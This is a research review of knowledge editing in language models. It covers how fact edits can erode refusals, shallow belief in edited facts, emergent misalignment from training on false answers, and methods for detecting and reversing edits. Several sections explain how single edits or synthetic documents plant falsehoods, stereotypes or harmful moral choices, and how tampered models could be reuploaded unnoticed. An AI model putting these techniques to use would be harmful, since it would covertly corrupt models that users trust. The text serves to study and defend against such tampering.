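The size of the effect is uncertain. The fake-news result did not recur when Hazra and colleagues used MEMIT (30.0% of answers were unethical before the edit and 29.6% after), and with ROME on a Mistral model the share fell from 47% to 24%. That topic has only 54 questions, and each result depends on which single edit the researchers happened to draw. The measurements also vary. For questions about conspiracy theories, the paper reports an unethical share of 19.5% for the unedited Llama 2 model in one table and 33.3% in another.

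The paper's preferred measure makes the effect look larger because it counts only answers that changed from ethical to unethical, not those that changed the other way. For Mistral, 13% of answers became unethical on average, but the total share of unethical answers rose by less than three points. The average share also rose for the other variants, by seven points for Llama 2 with MEMIT and eight for a Gemma model with ROME. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis that includes similar experiments, finds that the effect also depends on which layer is edited, and in opposite directions for different topics.

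These changes barely affected scores on general tests. Llama 2 scored 46.9% on MMLU before editing, and the edited version with the most unethical answers on the six sensitive topics scored 46.6%. On TruthfulQA, one of the two tests Li and colleagues used to measure safety, that version scored 30.1% and the version with the fewest unethical answers scored 29.7%, despite the large difference in how they answered sensitive questions.

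Hazra and colleagues describe their edits as accurate information and warn that correct updates can undermine safety. But another language model wrote the answers they inserted, and these were then checked for whether they were unethical, not whether they were true. Such edits directly train the model to answer questions it should refuse. Updating a football player's club does not, so it could only affect refusals indirectly.

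### Why an edit might reach safety behaviour

Fact edits could affect safety behaviour indirectly, because that behaviour seems to depend on a small part of the model. *EVA* (2026), which uses editing to defend models against prompts designed to get round their refusals, cites earlier evidence that a small fraction of neurons largely governs safety. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports that changing a single direction in a model strongly affects how often it answers harmful requests.

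Fine-tuning and other changes made for unrelated reasons can also make a model less safe. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removing layers for efficiency reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. But removing whole layers is much cruder than editing a fact, and it also damages general abilities. Small changes do not always have large effects. *Imprint Reader* (2026) set to zero a small fraction of a Qwen model's weight rows, chosen for their apparent link to refusals, and the refusal rate moved by only a few points in either direction.

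The leakage formula for ROME shows what an ordinary edit would have to do. Let r be a direction in the hidden state that the model uses to signal refusal. Edit i plans a change dᵢ to the layer's output, and a dangerous request receives a share sᵢ of it. After n edits to one layer, the refusal signal for that request has shifted by about

s₁(r · d₁) + s₂(r · d₂) + … + sₙ(r · dₙ)

where r · dᵢ is the part of the planned change that lies along r. An edit therefore affects refusals only if the request's key overlaps with the subject's key and the new value also points partly towards or away from refusal. Suppose the share is 1% and a tenth of each change lies along r. Each edit then shifts the signal by 0.1% of the length of a planned change. As with other small leaks, the total depends on whether the signs agree: 10,000 edits shift the signal by about 10% of that length if the signs are random,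 which may be harmless, and by ten times that length if they all agree.

The signs might agree because every fact edit trains the model to give a short, direct answer, so the edits may share a component that points away from declining to answer. Similarly, Pletenev and colleagues found that a model seldom declined to answer after learning new facts through LoRA. This explanation is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by measuring r · dᵢ for a few thousand edits, without asking the model any dangerous questions.

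Another reason may be that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit only weakly protect directions used mainly for refusals, because refusals are rare in their Wikipedia samples. Those samples also lack the markers that separate conversation turns. This explanation is also an inference that no experiment has yet confirmed. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate even for ordinary knowledge, because it relies on a finite sample, and that the resulting leakage accumulates over successive edits.

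Some safety training could make this problem worse. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety training to changes that preserve the model's responses to general tasks. If the columns of K are a layer's inputs during those tasks, the safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0. AlphaEdit imposes the same kind of condition on fact edits. If the two methods protect similar samples of inputs, they make their changes in the same remaining directions. Later fact edits could then overwrite the safety changes, but only where the keys of the new facts also have components in those directions. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods on the same model.

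CrispEdit has a similar blind spot. It limits the change from the old weights θ₀ to the new weights θ by requiring

(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

where H measures how sharply the model's loss on the reference sample curves in each direction and ε is a small tolerance. Ikram and colleagues also use Wikipedia as the sample. If a direction matters only for refusals, the loss on Wikipedia text hardly changes along it, so the constraint allows large movements there.

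The developer chooses the sample, so they might be able to protect refusals by adding a few hundred dangerous requests to it, each with the model's refusal. This might take little effort, as Ikram and colleagues found that as few as 100 examples were enough to preserve the abilities they tested. Researchers would still have to check that this protects refusals of requests that are not in the sample.

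## Does an edited model believe the new fact, and does disbelief affect its conduct?

An edited model can state a new fact and still call it false when asked to check it. Fine-tuning experiments from late 2026 suggest that such a gap affects conduct. Among models taught to state a falsehood, those that kept more of their old belief gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether ROME or MEMIT edits have the same effect.

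*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief in a fact as the extent to which a model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as facts from its original training. The usual measure of edit success tests none of these, and often overstates even how well the model recalls the new fact.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

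Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-and-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on prompts containing the word "not". They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to the chat versions of Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5-7B. One edit changes the mother language of Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had learned this as a fact would not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother language is not English and then asking what it is. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the edit's new object ("English" in this example) on the CounterFact dataset.

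| Edit | Test prompt | Should be | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | high | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| "is English" | "is not" | low | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | high | 96.0% | 97.8% |
| "is not English" | "is" | low | 83.0% | 81.5% |

These failures follow from how the methods work. The key doesn't depend on the words after the subject's name, so it is the same in all four cases. A value that makes "English" more probable after "is not" also tends to make it more probable after "is". Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input forces a chosen output, and argue that the problem is inherent in locate-and-edit methods.

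The evidence for such a general conclusion is mixed. The main results do not include an unedited model for comparison, and such a model might also complete "is not" with the answer it remembers. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of the four datasets, 65% to 78% of the edits to Llama 3 succeeded, but the model gave the new object after a negated prompt only 4% to 8% of the time. The edits there did not override the word "not", which contradicts the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset. The reverse test did go wrong on that dataset, in 34% to 56% of cases.

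In a second test, the edited model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT's CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences with the new answer for 93% of the facts but judged only 37% of the same statements true. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86% and 31%. As the test is described, the right answer was always "true", so guessing would have scored 50%.

Part of this may be a tendency to answer "false". The opposite bias also occurred. After an editor called EMMET made edits from the MQuAKE dataset, the model completed 38% of the statements correctly but accepted 74% of them. Asking the same models about unedited true and false statements would show how strong these biases are.

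### The old answer comes back

If an edit leaves the old fact in the model, a hint may be enough to bring back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They put one of three texts before the edited prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often the chat version of Llama 3 (8B) then returned to the old answer on CounterFact cases. Without the added text, it preferred the new answer every time.

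| Added text | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 55% | 53% | 73% |
| Repeated old answer | 62% | 40% | 68% |
| Question | 38% | 37% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so these rates are not shares of all edits. They did not use AlphaEdit to choose the cases, so AlphaEdit's high rates at least don't come from selecting its own failures.

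A few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) contribute to the reversion to the old answer. The logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into probabilities for the next word, showed these heads adding the old answer at the end of the prompt, in layers well after the edited ones. Switching them off after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%, so the old answer remained more probable.

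Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge, but the heads may have been copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt instead of recalling a stored fact, since attention can copy earlier words and the added texts are all about the old answer and normally contain its name. A further experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers trained a small Llama model to stop answering questions on certain topics, then found strings of text that made it answer again. Removing the most influential 5% of singular directions from similar heads reduced the probability of the forgotten answer from 54% to 35%. This supports the idea that stored knowledge survives in attention, though the experiment used only 50 examples and tested a method that erases facts rather than replacing them.

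### Prompts, edits and synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a false belief. The first was a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the best of 20 they wrote. The second was editing the weights with AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports that another language model writes as if the claim were true. The main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and they implanted one claim at a time.

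The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests of belief included:

- writing code for a smart oven, to see whether the model used the wrong temperature without a reminder
- estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run
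- answering after a warning that recent training had included something false
- defending the claim over four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions.

The researchers also looked inside the model with truth probes. A probe of this kind is a linear classifier that takes a hidden state h, from when the model reads a statement, and computes a score

s = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Researchers fit both on statements they know to be true or false, so that true ones score higher, and then apply the probe to new statements. Slocum and colleagues used one probe trained on general knowledge and a stricter, adversarial one trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

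| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Seldom | Usually |
| Keeps to the claim when challenged | Often gives it up | Poor | Usually, except for the least plausible claims |
| General truth probe | Mostly reads the claim as true | Poor | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| Adversarial probe | Detects the falsehood | Mostly detects it | Misses the most plausible claims |

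AlphaEdit came last overall, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because it was designed for short facts with a clear subject and object, and each claim was a story several paragraphs long that the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. Giving it more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help. The result is therefore little evidence of how well AlphaEdit edits a simple fact, such as who is prime minister, though the consequences that edited models missed in RippleEdits suggest that locate-and-edit methods struggle with simple facts too.

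The general probe classified most claims from system prompts as true, yet the prompted models often abandoned those claims under pressure. This shows a weakness of the probe. A probe can evidently respond to a claim's presence in the prompt as well as to whether the model would maintain it.

Synthetic documents work because of their variety. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with the same number of paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Direct recall was therefore a poor sign of whether the claim had spread to the rest of the model's knowledge. The method takes far more work than an edit. The standard recipe used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per claim to generate, plus an equal number of ordinary web pages. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

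As a side effect of this training, a model trained on false documents about the drug Relyvrio began to mention the drug when asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. Adding the web pages and starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model did not learn to predict reduced these unprompted mentions but did not eliminate them.

A belief implanted this way does not always affect what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. It found that sentiment changed on directly related questions, but found no change in behaviour on downstream tasks. Slocum and colleagues' results may differ because their tasks called for a specific fact, such as an oven temperature.

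### Teaching a model what it does not believe

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model's failure to believe a new fact can affect conduct unrelated to that fact. Earlier researchers had produced emergent misalignment mainly with harmful training data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, but this study used false answers with no harmful content.

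The first experiment varied how wrong the training answers were. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, with answers at five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer is Madrid and the most extreme is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst, which hardly changed its general abilities. The trained model wrote wrong answers of the kind it had learned, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answer a higher probability.

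Models are unlikely to be trained on absurd answers in practice, so the researchers ran a second experiment, closer to knowledge editing, in which they changed one fact per model. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed, including Brexit, Germany's legalisation of cannabis and textbook facts about mitochondria and the largest ocean. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that assumed neither the true nor the false version, then had a model answer them under different instructions.

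| Training set | Instruction for writing the answers (Brexit example) |
|---|---|
| True | The United Kingdom voted to leave, and you are certain of this |
| Instructed-false | Answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never admit that this is false |
| Immersive-false | In a detailed world where Remain won, you know that it did |

They removed the instructions before training, so each model learned only from questions and answers. They then used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

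surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose the probe gives the true statements an average score of 2.0 and the false ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The surviving belief is then (2.0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. If training changes the averages to 1.0 and 1.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the surviving belief falls to −1, meaning that the probe now scores the false statements higher.

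Every model trained on a false version stated the falsehood, but their conduct differed. Across the instructed-false models, surviving belief correlated at 0.96 with the share of misaligned answers on one set of questions and at 0.77 with the share of concerning answers on a set from the UK AI Security Institute. Models trained on the true versions misbehaved at the normal rate. The 0.96 figure seems to leave out Pluto, whose model misbehaved more than its surviving belief predicts. With only 12 facts, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.93.

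The immersive-false versions caused less misalignment than the instructed-false ones for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 of 12 on the second, where the two tied on the mitochondria fact. For a few facts the difference was tiny. In most of the immersive models the surviving belief was below zero, so by this measure they had accepted the falsehood.

The change in conduct did not consistently extend to refusals. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested models trained on two facts with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The instructed-false Brexit model scored 0.042, against 0.020 for the model trained on the true version, while for the cannabis law the false version scored lower (0.018 against 0.038). All four scores are close to zero. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point of the original model's,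 but the false versions followed instructions less reliably, by five to eight points. The evidence therefore points to harmful or dishonest answers to innocent questions, which a refusal benchmark would miss.

Screening the training data would not have prevented it. On the seven facts tested, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false set, and GPT-4o, judging harm, flagged at most 1.25%. In a set of bad medical advice, they flagged 76% and 96% of the answers, respectively. Neither filter could tell the instructed-false sets from the immersive-false ones. These results are unsurprising because an answer about British membership of the European Union contains nothing harmful.

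### Disbelief, or practice in lying?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what a model says and what it still represents as true. Another possible explanation is that the trained model learns to be dishonest from examples of dishonesty, and its remaining belief in the true fact is a by-product. The instructed-false answers came from a model instructed to mislead and never to admit it. Training a model on these answers without those instructions could teach it to behave as if it were always under them.

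The comparison between the two false versions can't settle which explanation is right, because the immersive instruction both gives the model a story to believe and removes the order to deceive. However, misalignment rose less steeply with surviving belief in the immersive models, which favours the alternative explanation. If surviving belief were the only cause, models with equal surviving belief should have been equally misaligned whatever their instruction.

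Other results favour the original explanation. The order to deceive was essentially the same for all 12 facts, so it can't by itself explain why some instructed-false models misbehaved much more than others. Surviving belief also correlated with misalignment in the immersive models, which had no such order (0.80 without Pluto). Even so, a model might write more strained answers when it has to deny something it knows well, and those answers might teach more dishonesty.

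The researchers looked for traces of dishonesty in the training data by measuring how strongly each set of answers activated directions in the model associated with certain character traits. Only sycophancy was reliably higher in the instructed-false version of all seven facts. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may reflect the wording of their instruction, and that their data can't distinguish it from the cause of the misalignment. A cleaner test would vary belief while using answers from a single source. For example, researchers could train one model on documents that make the falsehood plausible, then train both it and an untreated model on the same answers.

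### How solid is emergent misalignment?

Two studies from the summer of 2026 reproduce emergent misalignment but raise doubts about what causes it and how broad and robust it is.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against later risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They concluded that the phenomenon depends heavily on superficial features of the data. This objection applies less to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who drew the style instructions for their false and true answers from the same pool to keep lengths comparable.

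*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the August study, bears more directly on editing. It used the original model's hidden states to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the training data. After training, the more similar prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harm was −0.73. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the effects of training on bad data spread from the training examples to whatever resembles them, and that such training does not give a model a general evil character.

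The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average, although the content stayed the same. This may help explain why the results in *Knowingly Wrong* were so strong, since its training questions, much like the test questions, asked for advice, opinions and drafts. The 0.96 correlation was also measured with questions from the original test set for emergent misalignment, which has only eight questions by Li and colleagues' count.

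### From fine-tuning to ROME and MEMIT

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA fine-tuning, so applying their result to locate-and-edit methods is an inference. The fact-checking and belief-depth tests suggest that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change a model's statements more than its beliefs. If a model becomes misaligned by stating a fact it disbelieves, these editors should carry more risk than a method that makes the model accept the fact.

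Locate-and-edit methods may have a weaker effect, however. *Knowingly Wrong* used LoRA to train models on whole answers in ordinary conversation, which could change how they respond to any question. A ROME edit affects other inputs only to the extent that their keys overlap with the subject's. CounterFact edits also use short statements for the model to complete, whereas misalignment usually appears in responses to questions seeking advice. But one model may receive thousands of edits, and any component they share would add up.

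Locate-and-edit methods would also help to decide between the two explanations of the fine-tuning result, because ROME needs only a subject and a new object, not text written under an order to deceive. If models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave more misaligned answers when more of the old belief survived, practice in lying could not be the reason. If they did not, the practice explanation would gain support. The experiment would need the same truth probe and test questions, and a noise control like Anand's.

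### True updates can also meet disbelief

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model can't check an update against the world. If its training data ended before an election, the correct name of the new president contradicts what it learned just as a false name would. This would extend the risk to the ordinary corrections people want knowledge editing for, but their experiments don't test it. The true answers in their control agreed with what the model already believed, and the researchers excluded events after its training data ended because the model held no firm belief in the real outcome.

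True updates may be easier for a model to accept than the falsehoods in these experiments. A change of president is compatible with everything the model learned about the previous one, if the update includes a date. "The president is now X" therefore conflicts with old knowledge much less than "Remain won the referendum". Real events also produce many consistent reports, which could serve the same purpose as synthetic documents. The usual input to ROME and MEMIT is a triple of subject, relation and object, which includes neither the date nor the reports.

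Comparing true edits with false ones is not enough to show whether falsehood affects a model's conduct. Researchers would also need to vary whether the model believes the edit, by including true edits that it rejects and false ones that it accepts. If disbelief rather than falsehood causes the harm, a rejected true edit would do more harm than an accepted false one, and developers could not make editing safe just by checking that every new fact is correct.

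## How well does editing work for planting misinformation or bias on purpose?

Editing works well for planting a short false or prejudiced claim, and a single such edit hardly changes a model's scores on general tests. It is less certain that the edit also makes the model more prejudiced or less ethical on unrelated questions, because on the main tests, a new tendency to give definite answers can look like a change in values. ROME is value-neutral in the sense that it solves the same equation whatever the new object is, so nothing in the method restricts it to facts.

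### Planting a false claim

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted falsehoods in five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing. Some falsehoods contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others, which they called long-tail, used specialist terms, such as the claim that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted claim. The table shows the scores averaged over the five models. The reworded questions use another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines.

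| Editor | Common knowledge, direct question | Common knowledge, subject reworded | Long-tail, direct question | Long-tail, subject reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 50% | 65% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 60% | 49% | 51% | 32% |
| In-context editing | 92% | 85% | 89% | 53% |

Before editing, no model gave the false answer to more than 5% of the direct questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail falsehoods are harder to plant, but the evidence from direct questions is mixed. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 (8B) gave the false answer for 90% of the claims about common knowledge and 52% of the long-tail ones, but two of the five models did so for more of the long-tail claims. The gap is much clearer when the question uses another name for the subject. ROME computes its key from the name in the edit, so the change carries over to a synonym only if the model produces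 similar keys for both names. This is more likely for vaccines than for osteoblasts.

### One biased sentence

Chen and colleagues also planted stereotyped statements, such as "Poor performer in math is female". After editing with ROME, the share of Llama 3's answers that agreed with the planted stereotype rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race.

They then tested whether planting one such sentence affected answers about other groups, using questions from BBQ, a standard test of bias. One question says that a woman and a man were late for a board meeting and asks for the secretary's gender. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the share of questions to which the model gives any other answer. The table shows Llama 3's scores after ROME had planted one sentence, averaged over five sentences of each kind.

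| Subject of the planted sentence | Gender score | Race score | Religion score | Sexual orientation score | Disability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 29.6% | 68.0% | 59.9% | 78.7% |
| Gender | 86.4% | 51.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| Race | 89.6% | 60.7% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| Religion | 86.4% | 50.4% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 69.6% |
| Sexual orientation | 81.6% | 44.4% | 73.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
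| Disability | 74.4% | 43.0% | 69.6% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness. Many of the rises are large, and one unusual sentence does not explain them. In a longer version of the paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that the race score rose by an average of 21.5 points across the five gender sentences, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

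But a model that named the woman and the man equally often would score 100%, the same as one that always chose the stereotyped answer, so the score doesn't measure prejudice directly. Each planted sentence also replaces the answer "unknown" with a definite one, so the edit may mainly have made Llama 3 less willing to say "unknown". The results in the table fit this explanation. A sentence about religion raised the gender score exactly as much as a sentence about gender did, and sentences about disability lowered the disability score. A useful control would replace "unknown" with an answer that goes against the stereotype, because if the scores rose as much, prejudice could not be the reason.

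Even on this reading, the edit made the model less careful, since it now guesses who the secretary was instead of answering that it can't tell. The result also partly supports the conjecture that edits share a component pointing away from declining to answer, but these edits overwrote "unknown" on purpose, whereas an ordinary correction replaces one name with another. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, which looked for unintended bias after edits to personal facts, left a similar doubt about whether the errors it found followed stereotypes.

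### Editing moral choices

Editing can also target a model's behaviour directly. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) replace the subject of an edit with a situation and the object with a good or bad action. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either credit the others or exaggerate their own contribution. Other edits change how the model judges an action instead of which action it chooses.

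The BehaviorBench benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, in three tiers of difficulty. The first tests whether a model recognises everyday social norms, the second whether it judges relatively clear cases correctly, and the third how it acts in real dilemmas. In one dilemma, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who can't speak. ROME and fine-tuning reliably shifted the targeted answers of open models towards good or bad behaviour, whichever the researchers chose. Answers to questions of justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and answers to questions of duty were the hardest.

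The effect of one edit on the other scenarios is a more important test of value-neutrality. Huang and colleagues measured moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the model gives the answer labelled as right, before and after a single edit. They report extensive shifts across models and tiers, and conclude that editing can push a model's wider moral choices towards benevolence or harm. They plot these shifts but don't tabulate them, so the results are hard to compare with others. By contrast, Hazra and colleagues found that harmful edits weakened safeguards mostly on the topic of the edit.

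Moral accuracy has a weakness like that of the bias score. Most of the datasets ask for a verdict, and Huang and colleagues balanced the right and wrong labels, so a model that had merely learned to always answer "acceptable" would score about 50%. If it had scored higher before the edit, the drop would look like moral decline. A rise in accuracy after a benevolent edit would be harder to explain by such a habit.

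Proprietary models don't expose their weights, so Huang and colleagues could edit these models only through the prompt. Benevolent instructions worked much better than harmful ones, and the newest models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, resisted harmful instructions better than their predecessors. We can infer little about weight editing from this resistance, because weight editing doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

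### Intact general scores, altered neighbouring facts

Chen and colleagues argue that users could not notice a planted claim by testing a model's general abilities. After a single ROME edit that planted misinformation, Llama 3's score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, asked without its reading passages, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on a set of general knowledge questions. Its scores on arithmetic and on judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed. A well-meant correction lowered the BoolQ score slightly more, to 59.9%, so users can't tell harmful edits from useful ones with these tests.

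The arithmetic score is suspect. Chen and colleagues report 99.6% on GSM8K for the unedited model, but Ikram and colleagues measured 73.5% on arithmetic with the same model. If the scoring accepts almost any answer, it can't detect damage to arithmetic, which seems to fail early in edited models. The conclusion is still plausible for a single edit, since very few single edits cause general damage.

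*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the data from both projects with false facts from RippleEdits and with questions that need several steps of reasoning. It covers misinformation, bias and safety violations. The table shows results for planted facts in the chat version of Llama 3 (8B). Portability here measures whether the planted answer carries over to closely related questions.

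| Editor | Edit success, before → after | Portability, before → after | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 22% → 99% | 22% → 58% | 42% |
| MEMIT | 22% → 72% | 22% → 39% | 37% |
| In-context editing | 22% → 60% | 22% → 52% | 64% |
| WISE | 22% → 100% | 22% → 99% | 100% |

An unedited model is unlikely to give a fifth of the planted false answers. If the benchmark uses the field's usual scoring, partial credit would explain the 22% score before editing, and the 99% score after editing would be too high as well. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test that judged whole answers, and ROME scored 90% and 52% on the same model.

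ROME's locality of 42% means that 58% of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. Mao and colleagues still conclude that malicious editing largely preserves general capabilities. The two findings are compatible because they come from different questions. Each locality question is tied to a particular edit, and in RippleEdits these questions mostly concern the edited subject, whereas the general tests cover hundreds of other topics. An edit that corrupts a model's answers about one person can therefore fail most of its locality questions without affecting a general test.

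The evidence that general scores stay intact is also less independent than it looks. In Mao and colleagues' table for Llama 3, the unedited scores and the rows for safety-violating edits match those of Huang and colleagues to the last digit, and the rows for bias match those of Chen and colleagues. These two earlier studies measured slightly different scores before editing, so in the combined table ROME's biased edits appear to improve general knowledge by almost three points. Only the rows for misinformation are new, and in them ROME's edits lower scores by about one point on three of the four tests.

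Planted facts seldom affected Llama 3's further reasoning. After ROME edits, the model repeated every planted fact, but the share of multi-step questions it answered in line with them rose only from 16% to 21%. After edits that recorded real changes, the share was 46%. Mao and colleagues infer that models take up plausible updates more readily than falsehoods. However, 76% of the questions about real changes needed only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts, so the difference may arise because those questions were easier.

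### Who could misuse editing

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, that editing is a security risk. They think it attracts misuse because it takes little computing power, is freely available, works well and is hard to notice. Their main concern is the sharing of open models. Anyone can download a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, change it and upload it again, even under a name close to the original. The site doesn't check whether the changes match the uploader's description. A model offered as a better news summariser might summarise better and also carry edits that favour a political view.

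How vulnerable people are to a tampered model depends on how they encounter it. Companies that build or adapt models usually have the skill to avoid tampered ones, although an employee could make malicious edits from inside. People who download specialised models for their own work, such as journalists with confidential material, are more vulnerable. Youssef and colleagues consider people who read model-written text the most vulnerable, because they may not know that a model wrote it.

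Youssef and colleagues also address the objection that editing ruins models. They reply that researchers have fixed the worst failures and that editors outside the locate-and-edit family seem free of them. Later results for MEND contradict the second point, but the objection is weak anyway, because planting one claim takes only one edit. Another objection is that unedited models already contain bias and falsehoods. Youssef and colleagues respond that planted claims are more targeted, so tests for general patterns may miss them.

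Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them. Youssef and colleagues report that fine-tuning methods need hundreds of examples or more, while ROME needs one. Chen and colleagues' results weaken that contrast. In Llama 3, fine-tuning one layer planted 88% of the falsehoods about common knowledge, almost as many as ROME, and 67% of the long-tail ones, compared with 52% for ROME. ROME's advantage is only that it is more convenient and worked more reliably across the five models. Banning editing tools would therefore achieve little, but Youssef and colleagues' proposal that hosting sites verify how a model was changed would also cover fine-tuning.

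### Finding and undoing edits

Several studies have tried to detect planted facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), by the same group as the position paper, trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states and output probabilities. The classifiers reliably separated edited from unedited facts across two models and four editing methods, but an inspector must already have a list of suspect facts to use them. Mao and colleagues add that such classifiers don't transfer well to editing methods they weren't trained on.

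In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the edited model's weights, without access to the original matrix or any hint of the edit's subject. To trace edits, they trained part of the model on 600 edited matrices to name the object each edit had planted, then tested it on new edits. To reverse edits, they split the edited matrix into its singular directions and deleted the strongest few, where a planted fact tends to show up. The table gives the results for single edits. An answer counts as restored if its first token matches the original model's.

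| Editor and model | Planted object identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8% | 64% |

These figures suggest that Mao and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing weight edits as hard to revert without the original model. Deleting 15 leading directions from one matrix of Llama 3 left its scores on six general tasks about where they were after the edit, even though Zhang and colleagues linked leading directions to general abilities. AlphaEdit spreads its changes over weaker directions, and the best reversal of its edits required deleting 2,162 directions.

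The restoration rates are best cases because the researchers chose how many directions to delete by checking which number worked best on the test facts. Someone inspecting a downloaded model would have no test facts to check against. Reversal also worked less well on MEMIT batches of 1,000 facts, restoring 47% to 67% of the original answers in three models.

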